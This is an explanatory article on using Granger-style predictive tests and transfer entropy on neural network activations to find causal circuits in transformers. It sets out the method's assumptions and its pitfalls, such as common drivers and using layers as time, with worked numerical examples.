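# Can Granger-style prediction from activations reveal causal circuits inside neural networks?

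## What would it mean to find a circuit by prediction alone?

In statistics, one time series "Granger-causes" a second if the first's past values improve forecasts of the second beyond what the second's own past allows. Economists adopted the idea to study events they could record but not rerun, and neuroscientists later applied it to recordings of brain activity.

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network produces its outputs. When a language model processes a sentence, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, and researchers can save all of them. Researchers often want to find a circuit, which is a set of parts and connections that work together to produce a given behaviour. They usually do this by intervention, setting an activation to a chosen value and observing what changes downstream. Could they instead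 find circuits by forecasting some activations from others, without intervening on the model?

### The parts of a transformer

Most large language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer as a set of parts that all read from and add to a shared running total. The model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention block, made of several attention heads, and a feed-forward block (or MLP, for multi-layer perceptron).

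An attention head moves information between token positions. At each position, it assigns a weight to that position and every earlier one, gathers information from them in proportion to the weights, and writes the result at the current position. The feed-forward block processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the block's neurons.

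Neither block overwrites what it reads. If x is the vector at some position as it enters a layer, then, leaving out a normalisation step, the layer computes:

- x′ = x + the sum of the attention heads' outputs
- x″ = x′ + the feed-forward block's output, computed from x′

This accumulated vector is the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a final function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The whole computation from text to probabilities is a forward pass. Because every part only adds to the stream, a head in the second layer can affect a head in the ninth without any part in between relaying its output. Influence runs only from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier tokens to later ones.

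Circuits made of single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore also uses the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is an auxiliary network trained to reconstruct the model's activations from a much longer list of numbers, with a penalty that keeps most of the list inactive on any one input. Each entry in the list is a feature, which corresponds to a direction in activation space and often has a meaning a person can recognize, such as text about sport or a particular grammatical structure.

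A drawback of the longer list is that it has many more features than there were original activations. Training also rewards a feature only for helping to rebuild the activations, not for being something the model uses. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) classify sparse autoencoders as correlational in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of causal methods in interpretability.

### A circuit for finishing a sentence

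A well-known example of a circuit comes from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Across 100,000 sentences of this kind, it assigned a higher probability to the right name than to the wrong one 99.3% of the time. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) investigates how the model does this.

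One simple procedure for this task is to find the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one left over. Wang and colleagues found groups of heads that carry out roughly these steps. At the second "John", some heads attend to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has already occurred. Other heads move that signal to the end of the sentence, where it makes another group, the name movers, attend less to "John". The name movers then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Including several supporting groups, the circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

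Wang and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computational graph that is responsible for some behaviour. The computational graph has a node for each thing the model computes in a forward pass and an edge wherever one computation feeds another. Researchers choose what the nodes represent. Wang and colleagues use attention heads, while earlier work by Chris Olah and colleagues used features.

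A circuit always performs a particular task, and the same part can belong to several circuits. The 26 heads include induction heads, which researchers already knew from other settings and which here help to flag the repeated name. So a list of what each head usually does would not have been enough to find this circuit.

Wang and colleagues tested whether their proposed circuit could do the task about as well as the whole model, whether it included every head the model used for the task, and whether it excluded heads that played no part. The circuit did much better than a cruder one but failed the hardest of these tests. So even in this small, closely studied case, the "true" circuit is an approximation that later work could revise.

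### Granger's idea and its name

Granger-style prediction comes from econometrics, where two series can move together with no obvious way to tell which drives the other. The British econometrician Clive Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, proposed a definition of causality that he traced to a suggestion by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. A series Y causes a series X if X can be forecast better from all available information than from the same information without Y's history. Granger based this definition entirely on the assumption that the future cannot cause the past.

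In the formal version of Granger's definition, "all available information" meant all the information in the universe, which he conceded was "completely unreal". In practice, a researcher picks a set of series and works within it, which can lead to an error Granger described in the same paper. If a third series Z causes both X and Y but the researcher leaves it out, the history of Y may improve the forecast of X even though Y does not affect X. Granger called this result "spurious causality". Common drivers such as Z are the most persistent difficulty in inferring cause from prediction.

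Economists adopted the test widely. Hendry and Teräsvirta (2013), in their memoir *Clive Granger*, attribute this to how easily people could apply it to data, and add that including more variables can reverse its conclusions. For example, the economist Christopher Sims found in 1972 that money came before income in this predictive sense, but found the opposite in a later study that included interest rates.

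Leamer (1985), the critic who recounted that reversal, argued in *Vector Autoregressions for Causal Inference?* that the test shows "precedence" and that economists should call it that. He pointed out that weather forecasts regularly precede the weather, but few people conclude that forecasts cause it. Granger never adopted the word. In a 1977 book, he and Paul Newbold allowed that "temporally related" might be a better term than "cause", but they kept "cause" because it was simple. By 1980 Granger was less apologetic. He remarked that he could just as well write "oshkosh" or "snerd" instead, but asked what anyone would gain.

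Leamer has the stronger argument, at least for readers who take the word "causality" in a neural network paper at face value. "Predictive precedence" is a safer description of an earlier signal that helps forecast a later one. Granger causality also requires that the earlier signal still help when the forecast already uses the target's own past and any other signals the researcher has conditioned on. Hendry (2017), in *Granger Causality*, goes beyond the name and argues that the practical test, which drops some lagged variables and checks whether the fit gets worse, cannot reveal causality unless the starting set of variables provably contains everything.

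Hidden common drivers are much easier to avoid in a neural network than in an economy, because a researcher can record every activation in a forward pass, along with the input that produced it. In practice, though, researchers analyse only a selection, such as the attention heads or the features at a few layers, and anything they leave out can be a hidden common driver. Yin and colleagues, whose method works from recordings alone, say they do not rely on theorems that assume no common driver is hidden.

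### Three claims that sound alike

If someone reports a "causal link" from part A of a network to part B, they may have evidence for any of these:

- A predicts B. Knowing A's activation improves the forecast of B's.
- Changing A changes B. If a researcher sets A to a different value, B comes out different.
- The link from A to B is part of the mechanism behind a behaviour. The model produces the behaviour partly by way of A's effect on B.

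The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranges causal questions in a hierarchy. Its lowest level is association, what one can learn by watching, and the next is intervention, what happens when someone acts. Predicting B belongs to the first level and changing B to the second. In Pearl's notation, P(B | A = a) is the probability of B among the cases where A happened to take the value a, while P(B | do(A = a)) is the probability of B when somebody has forced A to take that value. The two can differ a great deal. Leamer imagines someone holding a weatherman at gunpoint until he forecasts sunshine. Sunny forecasts ordinarily go with sunny days, so the first probability is high, but forcing the forecast doesn't make sunshine more likely.

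(The top level of the hierarchy concerns counterfactuals, or what would have happened in this very case had A been different. For most sciences that is out of reach. For a neural network it takes a second forward pass on the same sentence with one activation altered.)

The same mistake could occur with the name-completion circuit. Two of its groups of heads respond to the second "John" by separate routes. Across sentences with and without a repeated name, a head from the first group would probably predict a later head from the second even if the first head had no effect on the later one, because the repeated name drives both.

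A component can change B without explaining the behaviour being studied. Wang and colleagues found that setting a head's output to zero gave noisy results, and they suggest that later parts of the model may rely on the head's average output as a constant. Removing such a head has a real causal effect downstream. But a constant carries no information about whether the answer is "Mary" or "John", so a head that supplies only a constant is a poor candidate for explaining how the model chooses. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced outputs with averages over similar sentences, which removes the information that varies and keeps the constant part.

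Mueller and colleagues note that writers on causality use "mechanism" for a causal chain from a cause to an effect, whereas interpretability researchers often use it more loosely. In the stricter sense, a link belongs to a mechanism only if it lies on a chain from the input to the behaviour being studied. To show that it does, a researcher has to name the behaviour and choose a way to measure it, such as how far the model's score for "Mary" exceeds its score for "John". A researcher can forecast B from A, or change A and watch B, without choosing a behaviour or a way to measure it.

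### Why predict when one can intervene?

Neuroscientists have good reason to rely on recordings, because nobody can replay the same moment in a human brain and change only one region's activity. Researchers routinely do this in neural networks, which raises the question of why anyone would go back to recordings alone, a weaker kind of evidence.

A model's code and weights already specify every operation in the forward pass, so we don't need prediction to find the wiring. Mueller and colleagues observe that one can treat this computational graph as the complete causal graph of how the model turns inputs into outputs, but that it is far too large to interpret, so researchers must decide which nodes to keep. The residual stream makes this harder because it gives nearly every part a path to nearly every part above it, which means that A can almost always affect B. Researchers don't know which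 of these many connections matter when the model does a particular thing.

The main argument for prediction is that it needs far fewer runs of the model than intervention does. In the simplest interventional approach, as Yin and colleagues describe it, each candidate connection needs its own intervention. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 9,504 pairs of a head in one layer with a head in a later one. SAE features are far more numerous, and two layers with 10,000 features each have 100 million possible links between them. Yin and colleagues instead run the model once over a set of inputs, save the activations, and fit a regression that predicts later activations from earlier ones while forcing most of the coefficients to zero. They can use the same recordings to test every link. Researchers can also start before choosing a behaviour to explain. This appeals to Li, Han and colleagues (2026),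 who map attention heads in *Transformer Connectomics* to generate hypotheses for later causal tests.

Prediction saves less computation than the comparison with one-at-a-time interventions suggests, because researchers can use gradients (the slopes that also guide a network's training) to estimate the effects of many interventions together. The gradient method that Yin and colleagues treat as their main competitor takes two forward passes and one backward pass per input, regardless of how many links it scores. Their proof that regression takes less computation holds only under certain conditions on the length of the text and the number of places in the model they record from.

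Yin and colleagues aim for a "dependency skeleton", a sparse map of which parts depend on which, and do not present the regression coefficients as the causal effects of individual connections. A link on the map might reflect a real influence that matters for the behaviour, a real influence that does not, or a common driver that the recordings left out. Researchers still have to intervene to find out which, though perhaps on a few dozen links instead of millions.

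## How is predictive precedence measured, and when does it show causation?

Granger's test compares two forecasts of a target signal Y. One uses only Y's past, and the other also uses the past of a source signal X, the possible cause.

### Fitting and comparing the two models

Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *One Thing Leads to Another*, a tutorial on finding causes in time series, give the standard linear version. The researcher chooses a number of past steps, or lags, Q, and fits two regressions:

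- Restricted model: Y(t) = a(1)Y(t−1) + … + a(Q)Y(t−Q) + error
- Full model: the same terms, plus b(1)X(t−1) + … + b(Q)X(t−Q)

The two regressions are fitted separately, so their a coefficients usually differ. If X's past helps predict Y but the restricted model omits it, that model's a's also account for whatever part of X's contribution Y's own past can predict.

The errors that remain after fitting are the residuals. The usual measure, as Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009), in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, define it, is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their variances:

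GC(X→Y) = ln( residual variance of restricted model / residual variance of full model )

A GC of 0 means that X's past does not improve the prediction. GC cannot fall below 0, because setting every b to zero turns the full model into the restricted one. If X's past halves the error variance, GC is ln 2, or about 0.69. If it removes 1% of the error variance, GC is about 0.01.

In a finite recording the full model nearly always fits a little better, even when X is pure noise, because it has Q more coefficients to adjust. The F-test checks whether the improvement is larger than that. For n time points and a full model with k coefficients,

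F = [ (RSS restricted − RSS full) / Q ] / [ RSS full / (n − k) ]

where RSS is the sum of the squared residuals. If X adds nothing, F should come out near 1, and a standard table gives the probability of a value as high as the one observed. For long recordings a researcher can instead multiply the estimated GC by n and compare the result with a chi-squared distribution with Q degrees of freedom.

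The number of lags, Q, can change the result. Suppose Y depends on its own value two steps back, and X is a slightly noisy copy of Y, one step late. With Q = 1, the restricted model can't use Y(t−2), but X(t−1) is nearly equal to it, so X appears to influence Y even though the influence runs only from Y to X. With Q = 2, the false link disappears. But each lag adds coefficients, and with too many lags, a short recording doesn't have enough data to estimate them all reliably. Researchers usually choose Q with an information criterion, a score that improves with fit and worsens with each added coefficient.

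The links that Granger analysis finds can depend on its settings. *VARX Granger analysis*, a 2025 paper that applies the method to data from neuroscience, physiology and economics, reports that some individual links changed with the number of lags, the choice of variables, and the strength of regularisation (a penalty that keeps coefficients small).

### Conditioning on other signals

A pairwise test can't separate a direct link from one that passes through a third signal, or from the effect of a common driver. The conditional version adds the past of other signals, Z, to both models:

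GC(X→Y | Z) = ln( residual variance given the pasts of Y and Z / residual variance given the pasts of Y, Z and X )

Z can stand for one signal or for hundreds.

Climate data illustrate the difference. Over the tropical Pacific, trade winds carry warm surface air from east to west, where it rises. Runge, Bathiany and colleagues (2019), in *Inferring causation from time series in Earth system sciences*, applied pairwise Granger tests to the eastern, central and western regions and found links between every pair, including some that make no physical sense. A method that searches for common drivers and indirect routes, and conditions on them, came much closer to the known circulation. *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* (2014) shows mathematically that a predictive measure without suitable conditioning also finds many false links in tree-shaped networks, where one signal feeds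 several branches.

### A common driver, worked through

Take a signal Z that is independent random noise with variance 1. It reaches X after one step and Y after two:

- X(t) = Z(t−1) + noise of variance 0.25
- Y(t) = Z(t−2) + noise of variance 0.25

The noise terms are independent of each other and of Z. X has no effect on Y, so setting X to any value would not change Y.

Suppose the researcher has recorded only X and Y. Y's past doesn't help forecast Y, because each value of Y reflects a new draw of Z. The restricted model's residual variance is therefore the full variance of Y, 1 + 0.25 = 1.25.

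X's past greatly improves the prediction of Y because X(t−1) equals Z(t−2) plus noise, and Z(t−2) drives Y(t). The covariance of X(t−1) and Y(t) is 1 and the variance of X is 1.25, so the best coefficient is 1/1.25 = 0.8. The regression reduces Y's unexplained variance by 1²/1.25 = 0.8, from 1.25 to 0.45. GC is therefore ln(1.25/0.45), or about 1.02.

That is a large value, and more data will only make the researcher more confident in it. The test also gives a clear direction, from X to Y, because Y's past doesn't improve a forecast of X. But that direction only reflects which signal Z reaches first. If the delays were reversed, the researcher would conclude from the same test that Y causes X.

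If the researcher also recorded Z, the false link disappears. Z(t−2) alone reduces Y's residual variance to 0.25, the variance of Y's own noise. Adding X(t−1) doesn't reduce it further, because X(t−1) contains only Z(t−2) and X's own noise. The ratio is therefore 0.25/0.25, and GC is ln 1 = 0.

This result requires an accurate recording of Z. If the researcher has only a copy of Z with added noise of variance 0.25, conditioning on it lowers Y's residual variance to 0.45. Adding X(t−1) lowers it further, to about 0.36, because X(t−1) carries additional information about Z. GC is then about 0.22, which is smaller than before but still entirely spurious.

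Conditioning can also hide a real influence. If X affects a relay M, and M affects Y one step later, then X influences Y. But once the forecast includes M's past, X adds nothing to a prediction one step ahead, and conditional GC is 0, just as it was for the common driver. *Causal Reasoning in Graphical Time Series Models* (Eichler and Didelez, 2012) therefore distinguishes signals that don't help one step ahead from signals that don't help at any number of steps ahead. X helps predict Y two steps ahead in the relay case, because its latest value has not yet reached M, but it doesn't in the common-driver case. In a circuit search, a zero at one step therefore rules out only a direct connection.

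### Transfer entropy

Linear regression sees only straight-line relationships. In 2000 the physicist Thomas Schreiber proposed transfer entropy, which replaces forecast error with uncertainty. Write H for entropy, the standard measure of how uncertain a variable is. Then

TE(X→Y | Z) = H( Y(t) given the pasts of Y and Z ) − H( Y(t) given the pasts of Y, Z and X )

This is a conditional mutual information. It measures the information that X's past shares with Y's present beyond what the pasts of Y and Z already provide. Like Granger's method, it compares two predictions of Y that differ only in whether they use X's past.

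Barnett and colleagues proved that when all the signals are jointly Gaussian, meaning that they follow a multivariate normal distribution, the two measures differ only by a factor of 2. A normal variable with variance v has entropy ½ ln(2πev). For Gaussian signals, what remains uncertain about Y after conditioning is exactly the regression residual, and its variance is the same whatever values the other signals took. So transfer entropy is

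½ ln(2πe × restricted variance) − ½ ln(2πe × full variance) = ½ ln( restricted variance / full variance )

The constants cancel, leaving half the GC value. If the noises in the common-driver example are Gaussian, the transfer entropy from X to Y is about 0.51 nats, or 0.74 bits. Using information theory instead of regression does not correct for the omission of Z.

Transfer entropy can detect nonlinear relationships that linear GC misses. If X is symmetric noise around zero and Y(t) = X(t−1)² + noise, the linear correlation between them and the linear GC are both zero, even though Y depends only on X's previous value and noise. Transfer entropy detects this dependence. *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010) shows that a stationary Gaussian autoregressive process must be linear, so transfer entropy has no such advantage with Gaussian data.

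Transfer entropy is harder to estimate than GC because it is more general. GC requires estimating only a few variances, whereas transfer entropy in its general form requires estimating whole probability distributions. Simple methods, such as sorting values into bins, often fail to converge on the right answer. Barnett and colleagues also knew of no general formula for how the estimate behaves when the true value is zero. Researchers therefore build "surrogate" data in which X has no link to Y, and check whether the estimate from the real data is unusually high compared with the surrogate estimates.

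Surrogates can be flawed too. The traditional method shuffles X or shifts it in time. *Estimating Transfer Entropy in Continuous Time Between Neural Spike Trains* (Shorten, Spinney and Lizier, 2021) points out that this breaks every relationship X has, including its relationship with Z, the signals being conditioned on. The right surrogates would keep X related to Z but have it add nothing beyond Z. When there was a strong common driver, the traditional method gave very high rates of false links. The paper's alternative exchanges stretches of X's history only between moments when the other histories are similar.

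Another way to handle curved relationships is to forecast with a neural network. *Learning Granger Causality under Latent Confounding via Intervention-Induced Heterogeneity* (2025) treats the next value of a target Y as some function of every signal's history, plus noise. It defines X as non-causal for Y if replacing X's history with any other never changes the function's output. Replacing the history resembles an intervention, but it changes the inputs of a forecasting model, not the system that produced the data.

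Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, used a large language model to make the predictions. They measured how well it predicted one speaker's next message, then blocked its attention from that message to the other speaker's earlier ones and measured again. In 300 conversations where one person tried to persuade another to give to charity, the persuader's messages improved prediction of the other person's by 1.70 bits per token, compared with 0.05 in the opposite direction. Although the method intervenes on a transformer's attention, the result describes the conversation and not the model's circuits.

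### What a causal reading assumes

Eichler and Didelez state conditions under which a forecast from recorded time series also gives the effect of an intervention. Suppose a researcher has recorded a set of signals that includes X and Y. The key requirement is that, given the whole history of those signals, Y's future has the same distribution whether X took its latest value naturally or somebody forced it to. If this holds, the recordings are enough to work out the effect of setting X. In the linear Gaussian case, setting X to a value x changes the expected value of Y by x times the regression coefficient.

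In the common-driver example, the recordings of X and Y alone fail this requirement. Their regression coefficient of 0.8 implies that raising X by 1 would raise Y by 0.8, when the true effect is nothing. With Z in the set the coefficient is 0, which is correct. The trouble is that nobody can confirm the requirement from the recordings themselves. As Butler and colleagues stress, different mechanisms can produce identical statistics, so the step from prediction to cause always draws on something else the researcher knows or assumes. In practice that comes down to five assumptions:

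- The recordings include every common driver. Statisticians call this causal sufficiency. Leaving Z out creates false links, and recording it badly leaves part of them in place. *When Two Become One*, a 2012 paper on brain dynamics, combines the need to record all the drivers with the need for direct access to the processes that interact, under the name "complete observability".
- Sampling is faster than the influences it is meant to catch. If X is independent noise that affects Y one step later, and the researcher records only every other step, the link disappears. If each recorded value averages several steps, cause and effect can land in the same sample, and the test loses the time order it relies on. *CausalTime* (2023), which generates artificial series for testing such methods, notes that many real recordings are too slow. Brain imaging adds distortions from blood flow.
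- The model has the right form. A linear model misses the squared relationship above. It can also invent a link. If Z² drives both X and Y, conditioning on Z in a linear regression removes none of the shared influence, and X still appears to cause Y although the researcher has recorded the common driver perfectly.
- The relationships hold steady throughout the recording. If X raises Y in the first half and lowers it equally in the second, a single regression over both halves can find nothing. Signals that wander without settling around a fixed level also upset the usual significance thresholds, so researchers often analyse the changes from step to step instead.
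- No signal is an exact function of the others. If two sources are perfect copies, no regression can divide the credit between them.

A neural network computes its activations as exact functions of earlier ones, and this can make a conditional measure of prediction miss a causal effect. Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, give a small example. A coin toss sets A and B to the same value, and C then copies A. A forecast of C that already uses B gains nothing from A, so the conditional measure gives 0. But setting A by hand always determines C, so the causal effect is a full bit, the most that a two-valued signal can carry. Conditioning on B hides all of this effect, even though the researcher has measured every variable.

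Butler and colleagues describe a less obvious case without noise, in which X follows its own chaotic rule and Y's next value depends on the current values of X and Y. Two successive values of Y are enough to calculate X, so Y predicts X without affecting it, and they conclude that a test would report a false link from Y to X. A test can also miss the true link from X to Y. Two past values of Y determine X, and therefore what Y does next, so adding X cannot improve a perfect prediction of Y from its own past. (Likewise, adding Y cannot improve a perfect prediction of X from its own past, so the false link appears only when the model of X is imperfect.) A little random noise in each signal would make these calculations inexact, and Granger's framework assumes such noise.

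### Significant, large and important

A statistically significant link can be small. With one lag, n × GC has to exceed about 3.84 to pass at the usual 5% level, where n is the number of time points. A GC of 0.001, meaning that X removes 0.1% of the error variance, passes with 10,000 time points, while a GC of 0.05 fails with 50. Recordings from a language model can run to millions of tokens, and at that length almost any GC above zero is significant. Testing many pairs also produces false links. Across the 9,504 cross-layer pairs of attention heads in GPT-2 small, a 5% threshold would produce about 475 links by chance even if none existed.

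It is tempting to rank links by the size of GC instead. Cattafesta, Dawson and Srivastava (2026), in *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy*, show why that can mislead even when every link is real. They consider a linear system in which X drives Y, and define the causal response as the size of Y's reaction to a typical fluctuation in X, relative to the noise in Y. If r is the correlation between X and Y at the same moment, then

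relative increase in error variance when X is left out = causal response × (1 − r²)

(The logarithmic GC is ln(1 + this increase).) The factor appears because GC counts only the part of X that Y's present value cannot predict. At a correlation of 0.9, GC reflects 19% of the response. As the correlation approaches 1, GC falls to zero and the regression can no longer separate X from Y.

Conditioning on more signals can only shrink the measure further. In resting-state brain scans covering 80 regions in 10 people, Cattafesta and colleagues found that the GC measure averaged 39.4% below the causal response when they conditioned only on the target, and 73.0% below it when they also conditioned on all the other regions. Their "causal response" comes from a linear model fitted to the same scans rather than from brain stimulation, so an unrecorded driver would distort it too. Still, the extra signals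 that protect against common drivers also make real influences look weaker. The common-driver example had a GC of 1.02 with no causal effect, so a high value doesn't guarantee causation either.

### Information transfer and causal effect

Some researchers conclude that transfer entropy and causal effect are different quantities, each worth measuring. Ay and Polani defined a causal counterpart to transfer entropy called information flow. To calculate it, researchers set the source to different values, rather than just observing it, while holding other chosen parts of the system fixed. They then measure how much information the value they set gives about the target.

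Two systems each have a pair of two-valued signals that start in opposite states. In the first system, each signal copies the other's last value at every step. In the second, each signal flips its own last value, regardless of the other. Both systems produce the same record: 0 and 1, then 1 and 0, then 0 and 1 again. Transfer entropy is 0 in both, because each signal's own past predicts it perfectly. Information flow is 1 bit in the copying system and 0 in the flipping one, but no analysis of the record alone could reveal this difference.

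Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, compared the measures on a cellular automaton, a richer system with fully known rules. It is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, and each cell updates based on its own state and its two neighbours' states. Under the rule they chose, most of the row settles into a repeating background, and patterns called gliders travel across it. Transfer entropy from each cell to its right-hand neighbour averaged 0.080 bits, or 0.193 bits after conditioning on the receiving cell's other neighbour. Information flow was 0.523 bits.

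Most of the gap comes from the background. Cells there repeat a four-step cycle, so 16 steps of a cell's own past predict it almost perfectly and its neighbours add very little. But the cycle exists only because the cells keep influencing each other, and changing a neighbour would break it. Transfer entropy is high mainly at the gliders, whose arrival a cell's own past does not predict. Lizier and Prokopenko consider both results correct and recommend using information flow to find out which parts affect which, then transfer entropy to study how the system computes.

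They also found that transfer entropy rose to 0.521 bits, almost the same as the information flow, their causal measure, when they used only one past step of the target and conditioned on the other neighbour. One past step is right for this automaton because a cell's next state depends directly only on present states. With a longer history, the cell's past begins to substitute for its neighbours in the forecast. This result is encouraging for recovering wiring from recordings, but it required knowing how far back to look and which cells to condition on, which a researcher searching for a circuit is usually trying to find out.

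The recordings must also include the combinations of events that reveal a causal effect. Lizier and Prokopenko use a philosopher's example in which a short circuit starts a fire only when something flammable is nearby. If the data never include a short circuit near flammable material with no other source of fire present, transfer entropy can't connect the short circuit to the fire.

But intervention disturbs the system, and *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) argues that it is unclear how far measures built on intervention describe an undisturbed system. In the copying example, Ay and Polani get a full bit of information flow only by forcing the two signals into matching states, which the system never reaches when left to run.

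## What can stand in for time inside a transformer?

Granger's method needs an order in which some values come before others, and a forward pass has two such orders, by layer and by token. In the text "Mary moved to New York", if layers stand in for time, the past of a layer-5 activation at "York" is whatever the network computed in the layers below. If tokens stand in for time, its past is whatever the same part of layer 5 computed at "Mary", "moved", "to" and "New".

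### Layers as time

Some researchers treat depth as time. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) models the residual stream as a process that takes one step per layer, and measures how similar its states are when they are different numbers of layers apart. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) tracks individual values in the stream from layer to layer, much as a neuroscientist tracks a neuron over time.

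The arithmetic of the residual stream seems to invite this. Let h(ℓ, p) be the stream at position p as it enters layer ℓ. Then

h(ℓ+1, p) = h(ℓ, p) + F( h(ℓ, 1), …, h(ℓ, p) )

where F is everything the layer's attention heads and feed-forward block add. The next state is the current state plus a change, as in a regression with one lag. But F has no inputs other than the stream at this layer, and its weights are frozen. If we know the stream at every position in one layer, we can calculate it in the next layer, then the one after that, and so on up to the output.

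Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, call this the residual Markov property. To check it, they ran a small model on "What language is spoken in France?" and replaced the stream at one layer with the stream from "What is the capital of Australia?" Whichever of the 30 layers they chose, the model answered "Canberra", with exactly the same output probabilities as in the Australia run. A second model, with 24 layers, also matched exactly at every layer. The architecture guarantees this result, so the experiment mainly confirms that the software doesn't pass information between layers outside the stream.

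This is bad news for a Granger test over layers. Let Y be any activation that layer ℓ computes. Given the whole stream entering that layer, no uncertainty about Y remains, and an earlier activation X cannot reduce it further:

TE(X→Y | h(ℓ) at all positions) = 0 − 0 = 0

(The regression version of GC would be the logarithm of 0/0, which is undefined.) The zero applies to real influences as well as false ones. In GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit, the heads that flag the repeated name affect the name movers by writing to the residual stream. If we conditioned on the whole stream just below the name movers, the earlier heads would not improve the prediction, and the circuit would not appear in the results.

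Any nonzero GC over layers therefore depends on what the researcher left out of the conditioning set. For example, consider a stream of only two numbers, a and b, in which every layer adds b to a and leaves b unchanged, so a(1) = a(0) + b and a(2) = a(1) + b. The starting values a(0) and b are independent, each with variance 1. If the researcher records only a, the best linear forecast of a(2) from a(1) has an error variance of 0.5. Adding a(0) makes the forecast perfect, because a(1) − a(0) equals the missing b. GC is then infinite, which would suggest that a(0) influences a(2) without going through a(1), even though the network has no such connection.

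Because layers are nonlinear, a linear regression leaves some error even when it uses the complete residual stream, and an earlier activation may reduce that error.

Zhang, Dong and Xu (2025) use a reduced state of this kind in *Emergent Hierarchical Structure in Large Language Models*. They average the stream over all tokens, which discards what happened at each token. They then assume only that depth is "near-Markov", meaning that a layer adds little information about the layer two steps up once the layer between them is known. In eight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, an indirect check based on the similarity of layers gave an average leftover dependence between 0.002 and 0.025. Dependence this small can still be highly statistically significant in a long recording, and with the complete state it would be exactly zero.

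In some recent models, one layer's stream is not the whole state. *Depth Memory* (2026) describes Attention Residuals, a design from the Kimi Team in which each layer reads a weighted mixture of all earlier layers' outputs instead of their plain sum, so layer 9 can draw on layer 2 directly. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports a language model with a version that uses fewer resources. It adds up outputs within blocks of four transformer layers and lets later layers select among the blocks. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another design, in which some layers reuse an earlier layer's keys and values (the vectors that attention searches and gathers). In models like these, an earlier activation can improve a forecast that already uses the current layer's complete input, and the improvement can reflect a real causal link. The derivation holds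 again if the "state" includes everything that later layers can still read.

### A head has no earlier self

Granger causality also requires the target's own past, and an attention head has no past across layers. Head 3 of layer 5 produces its output at a given token only once. Layer 4 also has a head 3, but that head has different weights and may compute something unrelated. Mechanistic Validity's *C07 — Granger Causality*, a documentation page for one set of interpretability tools, gives a formula that conditions head j on "head j" in the previous layer, which is a different head.

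One repair is to use a fixed direction in the residual stream as the target. Its value after a layer is its value before the layer plus whatever the layer added along that direction, so the own-past term accounts for the value carried forward. The test then measures whether the source helps predict what the layer added. *Transformer Dynamics* gives some evidence that the order of the layers matters in such series. Individual values in the stream traced an average of 10.74 rotations when plotted over the layers, compared with about zero when the researchers shuffled the layers.

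But a direction may not mean the same thing in layer 20 as in layer 2. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) found that the residual stream changes only modestly between adjacent layers, and less in larger models, though its average size grows with depth. Small changes can add up over dozens of layers. Also, because neighbouring layers are so similar, the target's own past predicts it so well that any source can add little to the prediction.

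A second repair is to track features instead of directions. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* trains one sparse autoencoder on all layers, so the same feature can be followed from layer to layer. It finds many features active at several layers. Other researchers train a separate autoencoder for each layer and then match the features. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025), which maps features between layers, cites earlier evidence that most features in the stream change relatively little. *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024) matches features without running any text through the model, and finds matching harder when more than 100 features are active at once.

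Matching works best for features that respond to a single token, such as "Cruz" or "Matt". *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared automatically written descriptions of matched features in neighbouring layers, and found an average similarity of 0.682 for the most strongly matched pairs and 0.157 for the weakest. The strong pairs were overwhelmingly single-token features. So a researcher can reliably trace a feature back through earlier layers if it mostly records which word is present. Tracing is likely to be much less reliable for features that the layers build up or transform, which matter more in a search for circuits.

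The simplest fix is to drop the term for an activation's own past and regress later activations on earlier ones, as Yin and colleagues do. A head has no value before its layer runs, so it has no past to include. The regression then measures predictive dependence, which is not strictly Granger causality.

Researchers who use layers as time also need many tokens. GPT-2 small has only 12 layers, too few time points for a regression, and each layer has different weights, so the relationships change from one step to the next. The usual solution is to fit each pair of layers separately, using tokens as the repeated observations. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, links features in adjacent layers when their activations rise and fall together across the tokens of a prompt, with the order of the layers giving each link its direction.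 It then removes groups of linked features to see whether the model's behaviour changes. Neighbouring tokens are far from independent, so 10,000 of them contain less evidence than 10,000 independent observations would.

### Tokens as time

An attention head runs at every token with the same weights. Over a text of 1,000 tokens, it produces a series of 1,000 outputs, and each output after the first has earlier ones before it. This looks much more like the data Granger had in mind.

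Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, build a model of this kind for the features of a single layer. They write each feature's value at token t as

feature i at t = weighted sum of features at earlier tokens + weighted sum of other features at t + noise

and train an autoencoder to find the features and the weights together, with a penalty that keeps most weights at zero. They prove that the method can recover the features and links, up to relabelling and rescaling, if the data satisfy several conditions.

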